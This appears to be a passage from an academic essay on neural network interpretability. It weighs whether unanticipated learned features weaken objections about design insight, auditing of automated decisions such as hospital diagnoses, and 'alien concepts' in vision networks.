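The complaint that learned features teach designers nothing is weakened more than the other two. It depends on new features being impossible to explain, but several were easy to explain. Olah and colleagues described high-low frequency detectors well enough for an engineer to attempt a copy, and pathologists can now look for tumour cells touching fat without any network. The complaint is still partly right, because most of what networks learn has no explanation that a designer could use.

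Unanticipated features strengthen the objection that nobody can check a learned system's decisions, mainly because auditors do not know what to look for, and less because they lack words for it. However, auditors can also check a system without explanations. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a feature from interpreting it. Researchers can locate a direction in the network's activations, measure when it is active and switch it off to see what changes, without knowing what it represents. A hospital could use this method to learn that an unnamed signal affects its network's diagnoses.

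The hospital would still not know whether the signal should affect them, because that depends on what the signal is. The person a decision is about has the same problem. Cappelen and Dever cite European data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of some automated decisions. Telling a patient that "Feature 4,127 was active" would give them nothing to question or correct, even if it were true.

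Features that are merely unanticipated add little to the objection that networks rely on concepts people do not have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" only for concepts that matter to a machine's computation and that people cannot understand even with effort and good explanations. The strong form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything important to how such a system behaves, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. They do not argue that either form is true, but they think interpretability research can succeed only if at least the weak form is.

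No vision network has yet been shown to use an alien concept in this sense. The best candidates are the signals behind adversarial examples and predictions of recorded race, but people may have trouble seeing these signals rather than understanding them.
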